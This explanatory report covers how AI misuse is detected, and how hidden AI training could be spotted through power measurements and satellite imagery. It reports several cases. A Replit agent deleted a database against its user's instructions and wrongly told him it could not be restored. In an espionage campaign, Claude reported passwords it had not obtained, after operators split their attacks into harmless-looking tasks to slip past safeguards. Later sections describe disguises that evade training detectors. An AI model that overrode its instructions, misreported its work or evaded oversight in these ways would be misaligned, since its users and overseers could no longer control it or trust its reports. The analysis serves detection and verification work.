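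Collections of captured files are a poor guide to how common AI-enabled malware attacks are. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 malicious programs that involved AI in some way, including some that only imitated an AI brand. Only 12 turned up on computers protected by her employer, the security company Palo Alto Networks. About 97% existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems where analysts run suspicious files, and most of these came from researchers and security testers. The company reports that it blocked every sample used against its customers, but it can't count attacks it didn't notice or attacks on other companies' customers.

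These searches also miss programs that AI wrote in advance, because a finished program needs neither a prompt nor a key. An attacker can also run an open-weight model without a commercial key. Google suspects that a group linked to China has installed such models on victims' cloud systems, where no AI provider can monitor the group's prompts.

### How little AI authorship proves

Most people who write with AI do so lawfully. They include many university applicants and, if the estimates above are right, perhaps one in six people who wrote recent research abstracts.

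John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If AI wrote all fraudulent emails and half of honest ones, and one email in 10,000 was fraudulent, learning that AI wrote a particular email would raise the chance of fraud only to about one in 5,000. The increase would shrink as more honest people used AI. A link to a fake bank login page would be far stronger evidence of fraud, whether or not AI wrote the email.

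## How AI misuse has been discovered from its effects, and how late

Victims often cannot tell whether an offender used AI, so the fullest accounts of real misuse come from AI companies, which can read what offenders asked their models to do. These accounts usually describe the activity in detail but seldom give a start date, so how long it went undetected is often unknown.

### Eight cases

Six of the cases below come from Anthropic. One is in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The other five are in its September 2026 report on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The seventh case, from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), is a Russian influence operation nicknamed Dark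 Clark. In the eighth, a university team secretly ran AI accounts on the discussion site Reddit.

| Case | First signal | Who noticed | Time from start to discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Sustained activity on Claude | Anthropic | Unknown | A handful of successful break-ins |
| Hacktivist attacking European political groups, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the campaign ran for a month on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 organisations |
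| About 70 fake news sites, 2025 | Near-identical articles, published within three minutes | Anthropic | About 6–15 weeks | At least 8,913 articles, with few real readers |
| Russian propaganda on Central African radio | A tip | All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | Unknown | Daily broadcasts |
| Grant application to make a virus more transmissible, 2026 | A classifier blocked the request | Anthropic | Unknown | None known, but the platform involved served dozens of researchers |
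| Dating apps with AI personas, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 25,000 people drawn into conversations in two weeks |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | False stories in news outlets, by the operators' own account |
| AI accounts on Reddit, 2024–25 | The team's own disclosure | Nobody outside the team | About four months | More than 1,700 deceptive comments |

The espionage case shows that a service can miss the individual steps of an attack and still detect the attack as a whole. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and their software divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. According to Anthropic, they were eventually detected because the activity was sustained. At its peak, their software made several requests per second, far faster than a person could type them.

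Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. That is quick for an investigation but slow compared with the attack. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours.

### Who notices first

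Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations (covert attempts to manipulate public opinion). The company found seven through its own detection systems or investigations and learned of the other two from outside tips.

One of the tips concerned a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a local radio station. All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, had traced the station's creation and funding to the group, and its tip prompted Anthropic's review. The operation had the widest reach of the eight that Anthropic rated, scoring four on the six-category Breakout Scale, where a category-one operation stays within one community on one platform.

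Outsiders have plenty to examine when an operation broadcasts every day, but an AI service is better placed to detect one that is still being planned. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It found no evidence that the later stages of the operation had reached real targets. Once an operation moves to other platforms, however, Anthropic can no longer see it and has to rely on public evidence and other companies.

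The second tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a returning offender on its own service. Anthropic investigated and found an account producing batches of exactly 50 tweets about Kenyan politics, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may have only part of the evidence.

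AI companies sometimes trace public evidence back to their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed Israeli research institute whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Attackers can also reveal their own activity, as they did with the exposed server that Google found.

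Dark Clark left much less AI-written material in public. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. An AI-text detector would have flagged little of it. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, which gave OpenAI a description of the operation in their own words.

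Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated Dark Clark in category five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but this is weaker evidence of harm because they had a reason to exaggerate their success. For the Iranian operation in the same report, OpenAI counted almost 100 articles placed under the names of invented journalists. Outsiders can check those articles more easily than the Dark Clark operators' claims.

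None of the known first signals in these cases came from a victim. This is partly because AI companies wrote most of the accounts, and victims are more likely to report a crime to the police or a bank than to an AI company.

### How late the discoveries came

Outsiders can calculate limits on some of the unreported lags. The accounts promoting the fake news sites mostly date from June and July 2025, and the near-identical articles appeared on September 11. Since the report covers only operations that Anthropic stopped from December onwards, at least 11 weeks passed between those articles and the ban. Either Anthropic connected the articles to its customer later, or it knew about the network for some time before acting. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, meaning before the sites had built a real audience.

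A former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to help produce propaganda. The editor spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's ban came at least nine weeks after the vote.

In another case, a Russian team began writing software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic must have stopped it within about 15 weeks. By then the team had loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards.

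Stolen keys can delay discovery because the offender's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name. The hacktivist in the table wrote software that rotated among stolen keys and mixed the attacks with the key owners' normal traffic. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

A ban may also come too late to prevent further harm. One customer used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs local models on local computers, so closing the account did not stop it. In northern Yemen, a group developing missile guidance software had already test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that work without Claude. The operator of the platform behind the blocked virus application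 regained access within days of a ban and began sending sensitive requests to more permissive models.

### Intruders in computer networks

Statistics on network intrusions give a better idea of typical delays because they cover many victims and do not depend on an AI company noticing. The usual measure is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the median was 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 in 2024.

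| How victims first learned of the intrusion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| They found it themselves | 43% | 52% |
| An outside organisation told them | 43% | 34% |
| The attacker told them | 14% | 14% |

Almost half of the victims in 2025 learned of the intrusion from somebody else. For ransomware, where attackers demand money to restore data or keep it private, the share was 59%. In most of those cases the attacker told the victim, which Mandiant notes is part of the ransomware business model. A short dwell time (the time between intrusion and discovery) in a ransomware case may therefore only mean that the attacker was ready to demand payment.

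The security company ZeroHunt, quoting a news report on Mandiant's study, says victims who found the intruder themselves took about nine days. When an outsider told them, the median was 25 days, up from 11 the year before. ZeroHunt says Mandiant attributes the rise to espionage and attacks through suppliers lasting longer. ZeroHunt also describes an 858-day intrusion at the American medical centre UNMC, which was discovered after a supplier issued a warning.

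These figures can't show whether AI has changed dwell times, because they don't separate intrusions that involved AI from the rest. The longer median could come from a larger share of long-running espionage among Mandiant's cases. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before much of the activity in Anthropic's September report.

AI may lengthen or shorten dwell times. Mandiant found that criminals were moving quickly while spies were trying to stay hidden for as long as possible, and AI can help both. One Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite it until they no longer did. But a high rate of automated activity can make an intruder easier to notice, as it did in the 2025 espionage case.

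AI lets attackers do more damage in the same amount of time, so defenders have to detect them faster to keep the damage from growing. Anthropic describes a criminal who went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Even when victims find the intruder themselves, the median time to discovery is nine days, about 72 times as long.

### People who did not know they were talking to AI

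In the Reddit case, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where members invite others to argue against their opinions, between November 2024 and March 2025. The team knew which accounts were fake. Some of the accounts claimed experiences that would make their arguments more persuasive, such as working as a trauma counsellor or surviving a sexual assault.

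The team's draft paper reported that no user had raised a concern that AI might have written the comments. Members had little evidence of it, since long, orderly arguments are normal on that forum. The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers told them, and informed the members in April. Reddit had removed some of the accounts by then, so its own systems may have detected something unusual, but the experiment still ran for about four months.

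The dating apps were harder to expose because they mixed AI personas with real people, about three to one. The operator paid the real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so a suspicious user who asked for a call might get one. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per recipient.

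Some users did become suspicious, and the operator's software kept track of them. Anthropic has not published what first alerted it, but it doesn't seem to have been these users' suspicion. Anthropic notes that no single exchange revealed the deception, because the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. Anthropic could read every message and still not know the most important fact, which was that the advertisements promised real people.

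### Agents that act against instructions

Agents can also cause harm their users did not want. In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

Users discover mistakes like this because they have lost something. When an agent harms somebody else, the user may never find out, and the victim may mistake it for an ordinary attack. Outsiders searching public scan records found the three attempted hacks on urlquery.net.

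Some failures would stay hidden even if the user noticed them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude told the operators it had obtained passwords, but they did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators were unlikely to report these errors to Anthropic, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic had records of the sessions.

Researchers gather public reports of such events in databases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that uses software to collect and group news stories. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly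 have followed.

Neither definition requires an agent to have disobeyed anyone. Counting disobedient agents would require their instructions and activity records, but many public reports contain only the user's description. If Lemkin had merely asked the agent to be careful, researchers might disagree about whether deleting the database broke an instruction or was a bad mistake. They would also have to decide whether to include laboratory tests, where researchers often try to provoke bad behaviour.

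An event enters a database only if somebody notices it, realises that AI was involved and makes it public, and a collector then finds the report. Suppose 10,000 harmful events happen in a year, people recognise AI's part in 20% of them and publish 5% of those, and collectors find half of the published reports. The database will contain 50 events. If people publish 10% instead of 5%, it will contain 100, even though the number of harmful events is the same.

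Publicity also depends on who was harmed and how new the story is. A programmer who loses a database may post about it within minutes, while a bank may prefer to say nothing. Journalists may report the first few agents that delete somebody's files and ignore the next thousand, so the number of reported incidents could fall as the problem becomes more common. Even an accurate count would not show whether agents had become less reliable unless we also knew how much they were used, because more use would probably cause more accidents even if reliability stayed the same.

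### Why detected cases cannot give a detection rate

The published record contains only detected cases, so it cannot show what share of all cases was detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. That number is consistent with Anthropic having missed 208 accounts if it caught 80% of those that broke the rules, or 9,568 if it caught 8%.

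The detected cases also probably make offenders look more careless than they are, because careful offenders are less likely to be caught. Several people in Anthropic's September report were strikingly careless. Iranian propagandists hid their locations with VPNs but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs to Claude. Another user told Claude he was an information security officer for the Chinese state.

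Anthropic's choice of cases adds to the distortion. The company describes the cases in the September report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of misuse involves spying or fraud.

An absence of cases is equally hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits strong safeguards, and it did find researchers using weaker models for work that its classifiers blocked on stronger ones. But offenders may also have had less access to the newest models, or used them unnoticed.

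Selection also makes detection lags look shorter than they are. Suppose intruders enter 100 networks and the victims eventually discover 60 of the intrusions, after a median of 14 days. The median for all 100 would be around the 50th-shortest delay instead of the 30th, and so longer than 14 days. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that victims have yet to discover.

### Measuring what goes unnoticed

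The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant test cases. An AI company could hire people to run simulated misuse campaigns through ordinary accounts without warning its monitoring staff. The share of these campaigns that the staff found would be an estimate of recall. Since the testers would know when each campaign began, the company could also measure how long detection took.

If the staff found 40 of 50 planted campaigns, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The estimate would apply only to real campaigns that resembled the planted ones. Testers who used well-known tricks would make the monitoring look better than it is.

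The Reddit experiment in effect tested whether the forum's members could spot planted AI comments, though they had not agreed to be tested. As far as the team could tell, members recognised none of the comments as AI-written. But all 1,700 comments came from one team using similar methods on one forum, so they do not count as 1,700 independent tests. Members might be better at spotting cruder accounts.

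A company can also search a defined group of customers thoroughly for misuse and check how many of the cases its normal monitoring had already found. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of biological research activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company has not published how many of the worrying efforts its classifiers had already flagged, a figure that would give an estimate of the classifiers' recall for that group.

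Two independent detectors can provide an estimate without any planted cases. Biologists use the same method to count animals by catching and marking some, then checking how many of a second catch carry the mark. If one detector finds n₁ cases, another finds n₂, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose an AI company finds 60 influence operations that used its model, and outside researchers find 40, of which 12 are on the company's list. The company caught 12 of the researchers' 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all operations, there were 60 / 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88, so 112 would have gone unnoticed. Economists use a method called detection-controlled estimation to estimate undetected cases from only one list of cases.

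The calculation gives too low a total if both detectors tend to catch the same kind of offender. Suppose 100 of 1,000 operations are careless, and each detector catches half of the careless ones and none of the others. Each detector then finds 50 operations, about 25 of which the other also finds, so the formula gives a total of 100 and leaves out the 900 careful operations. Detectors that use different evidence, such as an AI company's account records and a journalist's sources, are less likely to miss the same operations.

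The detectors also have to compile their lists separately. Anthropic found the Kenyan account through a tip from OpenAI, so counting that case as an independent discovery by both companies would make their detection rates look too high. Sharing tips helps stop offenders, but companies that want to know how many they miss would have to record what each had found before the tip arrived.

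## How power measurements reveal hidden AI training

Training a large model keeps thousands of processors busy for weeks or months, and they draw power in a different pattern from processors that are only answering requests. Someone with a meter on the right cable may therefore be able to detect secret training. An internet provider can record network traffic from far away, but measuring power requires some access to the machines or the building. Most of the research is therefore meant for future inspectors, who would check whether a company or country that claims to be only running finished models is also training new ones.

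### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The processors run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight should change (the backward pass), exchange their results and update the weights. In a large run, the processors stay in step because none can continue until the slowest has finished. They draw a lot of power while computing and less while exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses published measurements in which the cycle takes about a second, computing takes up 55–80% of that time, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

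Inference needs only the forward pass. A busy service adds and removes users' requests at every step, so its power use rises and falls irregularly.

Training on a text also takes about three times as much energy as inference on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). An inspector who doesn't know how much text the model processed can't use this ratio directly, because inference on three times as much text would use the same energy. A snapshot of the processor's activity isn't enough either. In 101 of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range for training, so they needed to see how the work changed over time.

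### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia processors have built-in counters that track power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs, which included training, inference, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific computing on nine processor models. They split the recordings into 30-second windows and trained a random forest to identify which ones showed training. It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly, detecting 98.9% of those that showed training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the rest.

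A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at that rate a processor doing no hidden training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster on particular programs, so some customers would set off constant alarms and others none.

The 98.2% figure is generous, even though almost half of the training runs were disguised, because the classifier had been trained on other runs with the same disguises. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of the training data. Average detection fell to 92.2%, though it stayed above 99% for the four families that spread training over several processors. Two families were harder to detect because their designers had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and the final version caught 43% of one and 87% of the other. The earlier version had caught as little as 6% of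 some of these workloads, but the classifier caught all of them once the researchers trained it on examples. An inspector using this method would need to keep the classifier secret or obtain examples of new disguises soon after operators started using them.

A cloud company that rents out processors controls the software that reads their counters, so its customers can't easily falsify the readings. A government inspecting the cloud company can't rely on those readings in the same way, because the company could invent numbers or replay old ones. To prevent this, the chips would have to protect and sign their own readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that the necessary protections do not exist yet.

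An outside meter can also detect activity that the counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own. The computer drew 68–80 watts more than the chip's reading with ordinary workloads, and 180–230 watts more with some of the disguises, because those disguises kept the rest of the machine busy.

### A probe on the power cable

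In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 processor, so they did not have to trust anyone else's readings. They took 10 million readings a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A two-stage random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate. Such fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second.

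The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in the processor's power during the weight update. Memory speed limits this step more than calculation speed does, so the processor is less active.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded four disguises. They trained the detector on three at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest one (a 95% confidence interval across the 17 models). Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised detection of this disguise to at least 98%. Because they wrote the rule after seeing this disguise, the higher figure does not measure how well the detector would catch a new one.

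The rule also raised false alarms when its threshold was set on some recordings and tested on others. Continuous monitoring would produce 17,280 five-second windows per processor per day, so even a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about 17 false alarms per processor per day.

The recordings were more controlled than real use in two ways. Unlike a working chatbot, the inference runs processed prompts without writing replies. The researchers also made sure that every training recording contained a complete weight update, whereas a larger model might take longer than five seconds between updates. An inspector would also need a probe on every processor, or at least on a random sample, and someone to make sure nobody tampered with the probes.

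### A meter for the whole site

A single meter on the supply to a building or a row of machines would be far easier to install and guard, but its readings would mix the main training run with everything else using that supply. The cable and chip studies used real recordings. Nobody has published suitable measurements from a whole data centre, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relies on simulation.

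| | Chip counters | Cable probe | Site meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 20, though 2 are enough |
| What the inspector must trust | The chip's own readings | The inspector's probe | The inspector's meter |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine processor models | 1,610 recordings from one processor | Simulated |
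| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms |
| Hardest disguises | 43–87% detected | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different windows, different harmless workloads and different disguises.

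The simplest way to find a rhythm is to look for a peak at one frequency. This works badly for real training because the rhythm drifts as processors heat up, slow down or wait for a congested network. In the simulation, a test of this kind detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but 59% when it typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second.

The researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows the rhythm as it moves:

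1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Compare each frequency with the typical strength in that frame, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Call the result L.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score.

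The score of a path is

V = (1/N) × [Σ L − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

where N is the number of frames and k_j is the position of the path in frame j, counted in steps along the 23 frequencies. The first sum rewards the path for staying on strong frequencies, and the second charges it one point for every step it moves. Suppose a rhythm is 7.4 times as strong as the background, so that L is 2, and it shifts by one step halfway through ten frames. A path that follows it scores (20 − 1)/10 = 1.9. A path that stays put scores only about 1, because it earns nothing after the shift.

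Inference also produces strong frequencies by chance, but they are scattered, so a path incurs a penalty for nearly every one it includes. In one simulated example, the best path through inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the computer can find the best one quickly by working forward frame by frame and keeping only the best route to each frequency.

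When the operator did not try to hide, this tracker found every run at moderate drift and 96% at the highest level tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so ordinary electricity billing records would not work.

The 1% false-alarm rate is approximate. The researchers set the threshold so that at most two of 200 harmless traces exceeded it, and two in 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

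### Watching for a whole day

A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. An inspector who wants to accuse somebody has to combine the windows. The researchers did this by turning each window's score into a multiplier,

e = 1 / (2√p)

where p is the share of harmless windows that score at least as high. A window that only 1% of harmless windows could match has a multiplier of 5. One that 25% could match has a multiplier of 1, and the least suspicious windows have a multiplier of about a half. The inspector multiplies these together as the day goes on and raises the alarm if the product passes 1,000. For a harmless site the average multiplier is 1, and if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. In the simulation, three of 2,000 harmless days caused an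 alarm.

The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. The combined test still caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. With 200 simulated runs, the margin of error on the 87% figure is about five percentage points.

The 27% chance of detection per window is an average over very different runs. The tracker flagged some runs often and others in only 1–7% of windows. For 15 of the 200 runs the rate was 2% or less, barely above that of an honest site. Each run kept the same rhythm and background all day, so a run that was hard to detect in one window was usually hard to detect in the next. If every window had instead had an independent 27% chance of detection, the tracker would have flagged about 78 of the 288 windows, compared with three at an honest site, and hardly any run would have gone undetected for a day. For 25 of the runs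 that escaped, the product was not growing on average, so this test would not have caught them however long the inspector watched.

The simulated training runs were already under way when the test began, which made them easier to detect. At a harmless site the product usually shrinks, because most windows have a multiplier below 1. After one day without training it would typically be around 10⁻²⁴, and a training run that began the next morning would have to raise it from there to the alarm threshold. The inspector would therefore probably have to restart the test regularly. With a new test every day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, an honest site would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

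That is still manageable, because there are far fewer large data centres than chatbot conversations. If one of 100 monitored sites were secretly training on a given day, about 90% of that day's alarms would be correct on average, even if the site used the strongest disguise.

### What a disguise costs

The researchers tried eight disguises at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of them. At two of the other three settings, the operator would have hidden only 24% and 12% of windows, and would have needed 159% and 375% more time, respectively, to train on the same data.

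The remaining setting hid 55% of windows without slowing the processors, and a variant of it was the disguise that hid 73%. With both, the model learned less from the same data. In experiments with a small language model, reaching the same result took 267% more computation with the original setting and 93% more with the variant. Retuning the training process reduced the variant's extra computation to 81%.

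Gargiulo and Kulp measured similar slowdowns on real hardware. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At a 69% reduction, a run takes more than three times as long.

A disguise that nearly doubles the computing bill would deter most companies, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might pay it. The extra work also gives the inspector more time to watch. If the disguise required 93% more computation, a 30-day run would take about 58 days on the same machines. The 93% figure comes from a model with 30 million weights, and nobody has tested whether the increase is similar for models thousands of times larger.

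### How much computing a meter can rule out

Some proposed agreements would limit the size of a training run instead of banning training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals, four of which set strict limits on the total computation in a run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. To enforce such a limit, an inspector needs to know how much computing took place as well as what kind.

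Total energy looks like a good guide, because every operation uses some. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the processor's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, and a meter can't show any of these. Kimpson and colleagues, the same three researchers who designed the rhythm tracker, worked out how much undeclared computing could fit into this uncertainty. As far as energy is concerned, the most that an operator could hide is

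[(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

C is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each might plausibly use. ΔE is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that might each use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. If they use only 80 units in total, the operator can use another 20 without exceeding what an honest site might use. That is enough for 40 hidden operations at 0.5 units each. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

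Using measurements from Nvidia A100 processors, the researchers calculated that an operator could hide at most 1.16 times the work the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. It is a cautious limit that an operator might not be able to reach in practice, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that full-speed capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 under the most restrictive conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work and measure the energy it needed.

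Even that may be too loose. If a site can perform 10²⁶ operations over some period, 5.9% of its capacity is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the strictest proposed limit.

### Finding the data centre

An inspector can only meter a site's power after somebody has found the site. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The group searches satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

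Observers can also estimate the size of a site from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the power its processors use becomes heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from the number and width of its fans, and allow for the heat from lighting and power supplies. They expect 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because analysts had taken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

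As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database, which includes 96 sites, covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be in smaller data centres. Some large buildings also have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A typical Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any visible fans.

Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site a tenth of that size fits in a shipping container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, because it comes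 from one image classifier that found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Unlike an office or a shop, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A site using a tenth of a megawatt is harder to pick out because millions of mid-sized commercial customers use about as much.

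Satellites could help enforce a high limit on computation but would miss many violations of a low one. Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 H100s, a tenth of what satellites can reliably find, and runs them at 40% of their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. It would perform about 7 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate it would pass 10²⁴, the strictest of the proposed limits, in about 15 days, but would need about 40 years to reach the loosest, 10²⁷.

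All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives underwater data centres as an example of sites that would be hard to find in aerial images, and suggests also checking the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment. Chip sales provide another check. Of 20.2 million AI chips, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

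Once somebody has found a site, images are good evidence of what its owner has built. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. A press release of April 21, 2025 reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although xAI had been offered permits for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

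Images reveal much less about what the machines are doing. Thermal images can show whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, said that one with a resolution of 3.5 metres revealed activity inside a large American data centre used for Bitcoin mining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, let alone training from inference.

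### What the evidence leaves uncertain

The main weakness of the site-meter results is that they come from simulated data. The researchers took their model of training from earlier work that drew on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real service. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher. They couldn't use a single processor as a substitute because it has no other processors to exchange results with. On one A100, the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

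Equipment between the processors and the meter could also weaken the signal. Grid operators dislike large, rapid swings in demand, so even a data centre with nothing to hide may install batteries to smooth them out. The inspector would then need a meter on the processors' side of the batteries.

Some harmless work uses power in the same rhythm as training. The five non-training loads that the detectors misclassified included a scientific-style program with a regular cycle and a processor's power-control system, which produced a slow oscillation on a real A100. Large batches of inference might also be mistaken for training. Gravitational-wave astronomers keep lists of known false signals from their instruments. An inspector could make a similar list for each site, but an operator who knew its contents could try to make training look like one of the entries.

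Even with a better meter, a detector that relies on power alone cannot distinguish real training from a program that performs every training step and then discards the updated weights, because both draw the same power. An operator has little reason to run such a program, but because it is possible, an alarm can justify an inspection but cannot prove a violation.

Less regular training is easier to miss. The tracker looks for processors working in step at 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. When the researchers simulated a run whose processors did not work in step, three other detectors caught between 47% and 100% of it. None of the three teams lists reinforcement learning among its tests. A model trained this way may produce many answers before each update, so much of the work is inference and the rhythm could be quite different.

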